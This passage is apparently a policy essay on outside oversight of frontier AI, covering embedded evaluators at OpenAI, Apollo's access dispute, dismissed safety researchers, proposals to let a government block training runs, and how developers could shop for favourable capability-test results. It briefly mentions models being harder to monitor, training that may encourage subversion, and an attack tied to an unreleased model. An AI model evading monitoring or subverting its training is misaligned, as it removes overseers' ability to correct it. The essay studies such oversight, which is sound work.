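Refusing a fee removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an evaluator that exists to study unreleased models still depends on the few companies that can grant access to them. It may fear that nobody will invite it back after it publishes a harsh report, much as a commercial board may fear losing a sponsor. OpenAI also approves the staff whom Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce plans to publish which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, which is a sensible protection because it prevents OpenAI from hiding its refusals.

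The rules on publication have improved since 2025. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published that year required assessors to get the company's written approval before publishing anything, and treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. Transluce now has editorial control of its report, although OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

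A more serious restriction is that Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though its staff will examine at least one. If Transluce had been working under these terms in June and had found something alarming in the unreleased research model behind the Hugging Face attack, it could not have told the public. It would have had to tell OpenAI and the nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the full report. Much therefore depends on that committee, whose members are part-time directors.

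Apollo faces a different restriction. It can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. This rule is defensible because an employee may be wrong or know only part of the story. But it may also keep Apollo from publishing the most useful things employees know, if no document records them and OpenAI won't confirm them.

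NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the arrangement fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

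OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. The reply is reasonable for a pilot. Mowshowitz seems right both to credit the company for voluntarily letting in credible evaluators and to conclude that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment.

### Apollo's complaint

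Within three weeks, Apollo and OpenAI were in dispute over the arrangement. In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access the company had intended to give. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Chen said OpenAI was disappointed by an attempt to influence its decisions while talks were continuing.

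The two statements may conflict less than they seem to. Chen was talking about initial access, and Apollo's assessment was always meant to have two stages, so OpenAI may intend to widen access later. But Meinke was describing what OpenAI considered the full scope. Without seeing the written terms and the messages between the two organizations, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI cut back what it had promised or Apollo expected more than OpenAI had agreed to.

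Only the first of the four claims Apollo was to assess is about whether training encourages subversion. The others concern tests, internal use and monitoring. With access to one part of one model's training, Apollo could say something about part of the first claim for that model, and hardly anything about the other three. Nightingale reached a similar conclusion in a memo, calling the access "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that Apollo had earlier said the pilot's terms fell short of its own standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

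An ethics board that can't get the documents it wants can withhold its approval, though the Rennes committee chose not to. Apollo Research has no approval to withhold, so it can only stop participating or speak publicly. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) had called Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly an essential part of the agreement, and within three weeks Apollo had reason to use that right. Public complaint is a crude way to settle a disagreement over scope, but it did let outsiders learn about this one before the final report.

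### Three dismissals

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, which made talking to evaluators look riskier. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

The three researchers gave different accounts of what OpenAI had told them. Korbak said the company told him, in person and not in writing, that it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Wang said she was told it was because she had opened an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, that she had asked for its removal when she no longer needed it, and that she told the executive within minutes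 of opening a sensitive message by mistake. In their joint letter, the researchers said Balesni had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. All three denied being the source of a press report that OpenAI's newest models were harder to monitor.

OpenAI said an investigation had found a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. An internal memo praised the three researchers' work and denied that the company had dismissed them for raising concerns. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the company did not directly answer questions about which policies the researchers had broken. It may have had legal reasons to keep the details private.

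The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or restricting outside auditors. OpenAI did not end its work with METR. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reported that the company was already completing contracts with outside assessors, and METR was among the four groups it announced five weeks later. The fear of restrictions looks better founded, given the approved lists and the dispute with Apollo, though a company might impose those limits for ordinary security reasons.

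Whichever account is right, an employee who wants to warn an evaluator now has to guess what they are allowed to share. A company could state in writing which facts staff may always share with embedded evaluators, just as it states which facts they may never give to a journalist. Staff would then know in advance what they could safely say, and a company that dismissed someone for a real leak could more easily show that the leak was the reason.

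### Giving a government the power to block

None of the arrangements so far lets an outsider stop a run. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that would let the government block training it considered too dangerous. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies the law would restrict. Frontier developers would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and admit embedded evaluators with employee-like access. They would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Amodei opposes a general pause.

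Anthropic has started with a shorter wait. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company will wait 14 days before letting a new frontier model work on the next one, and that it has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. A wait protects people only if somebody uses it to look for problems. Transluce's pilot takes six weeks and Apollo's was to take four months, so 14 days would be too short for either. A wait of 60 to 90 days would be long enough for Transluce's pilot but not for Apollo's, unless the evaluators had started work during training.

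OpenAI has proposed limits tied to human capabilities, according to EconoTimes. Unlike a fixed wait, shared thresholds of this kind would slow a company only when its model had become capable enough to matter. They would also address a weakness of separate company panels, where the public's protection depends on the most lenient panel. But someone has to measure whether a model has crossed a threshold, and a developer that measures its own model can shop for a favorable result, much as a research sponsor can shop for a lenient ethics board.

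Suppose the limit is a score of 50 on some test, a model's true score is 52, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. One test will put the model under the limit about 25% of the time. If the company runs the test four times and reports the lowest score, the chance rises to

1 − 0.75⁴ ≈ 68%.

Test results can be skewed without anyone lying if engineers find reasons to repeat disappointing tests but not welcome ones. An outside tester, or a rule that every result must be recorded, would remove most of the problem.

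### Capture, expertise and secrecy

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. Capture occurs when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The fear is that leading companies will write rules they can easily afford and smaller rivals can't. Compliance costs of $10 million a year would take 0.1% of a $10 billion budget but 10% of a $100 million one. Lawmakers could reduce this effect by applying the rules only to the largest runs, which small companies can't afford anyway.

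Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, worries about nearly the opposite outcome. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but questions whether the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning that race when Amodei called for a slower one. Unlike Sacks, whose complaint is an argument for fewer rules, Karpf is arguing for rules written by someone outside the industry. The plan partly answers both critics by including a power that the government could use against Anthropic, though it is unclear whether officials would ever use it.

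A regulator also needs people who understand frontier models. According to Faisal, OpenAI has resisted publicly led oversight, arguing that the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate such models and that companies can host outside evaluators instead. The shortage is real, but it affects both options, because outside evaluators and a government agency would both draw on the same small group of people. Britain's drug regulator deals with a similar shortage by calling on a standing panel of experts for unusual trials. An AI regulator could appoint evaluators to work inside companies and report to it, which would also stop the companies from choosing their own examiners.

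The danger of helping attackers and rivals is a good reason to limit what reviewers publish, but not what they see. Drug regulators routinely read trade secrets that they are not allowed to disclose. Under Transluce's agreement, the board's committee likewise receives the unredacted report. This arrangement is weaker because the committee, unlike a regulator, belongs to the organisation under review.

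The remaining objection to embedded evaluators is that they can't block anything. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) accepts that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if findings carry little weight in decisions. Publishing the findings can give them some of that weight. NPR reports that a recent outside assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development prompted calls for new regulation. But publication takes months to have an effect, and a dangerous run may need to be stopped within hours.

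A reviewer needs both access and power, because the share of dangerous runs it prevents is the share it detects multiplied by the share of its warnings that lead to action. Suppose embedded evaluators would detect 80% of dangerous runs, but the company would heed only half of their warnings, so they would prevent 40%. A government body that can stop any run but reads only the company's documents might detect and prevent 30%. If the evaluators reported to that body and it acted on every warning, together they would prevent 80%.

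The combination would also stop more sound runs. If the evaluators raised false alarms about 10% of sound runs, the government body would stop all of those, while the company would have stopped only half. A regulator could limit the damage by first ordering a short halt, perhaps a few days, in which the company could answer the warning with evidence. If the answer was good, the company could resume the run from a checkpoint.
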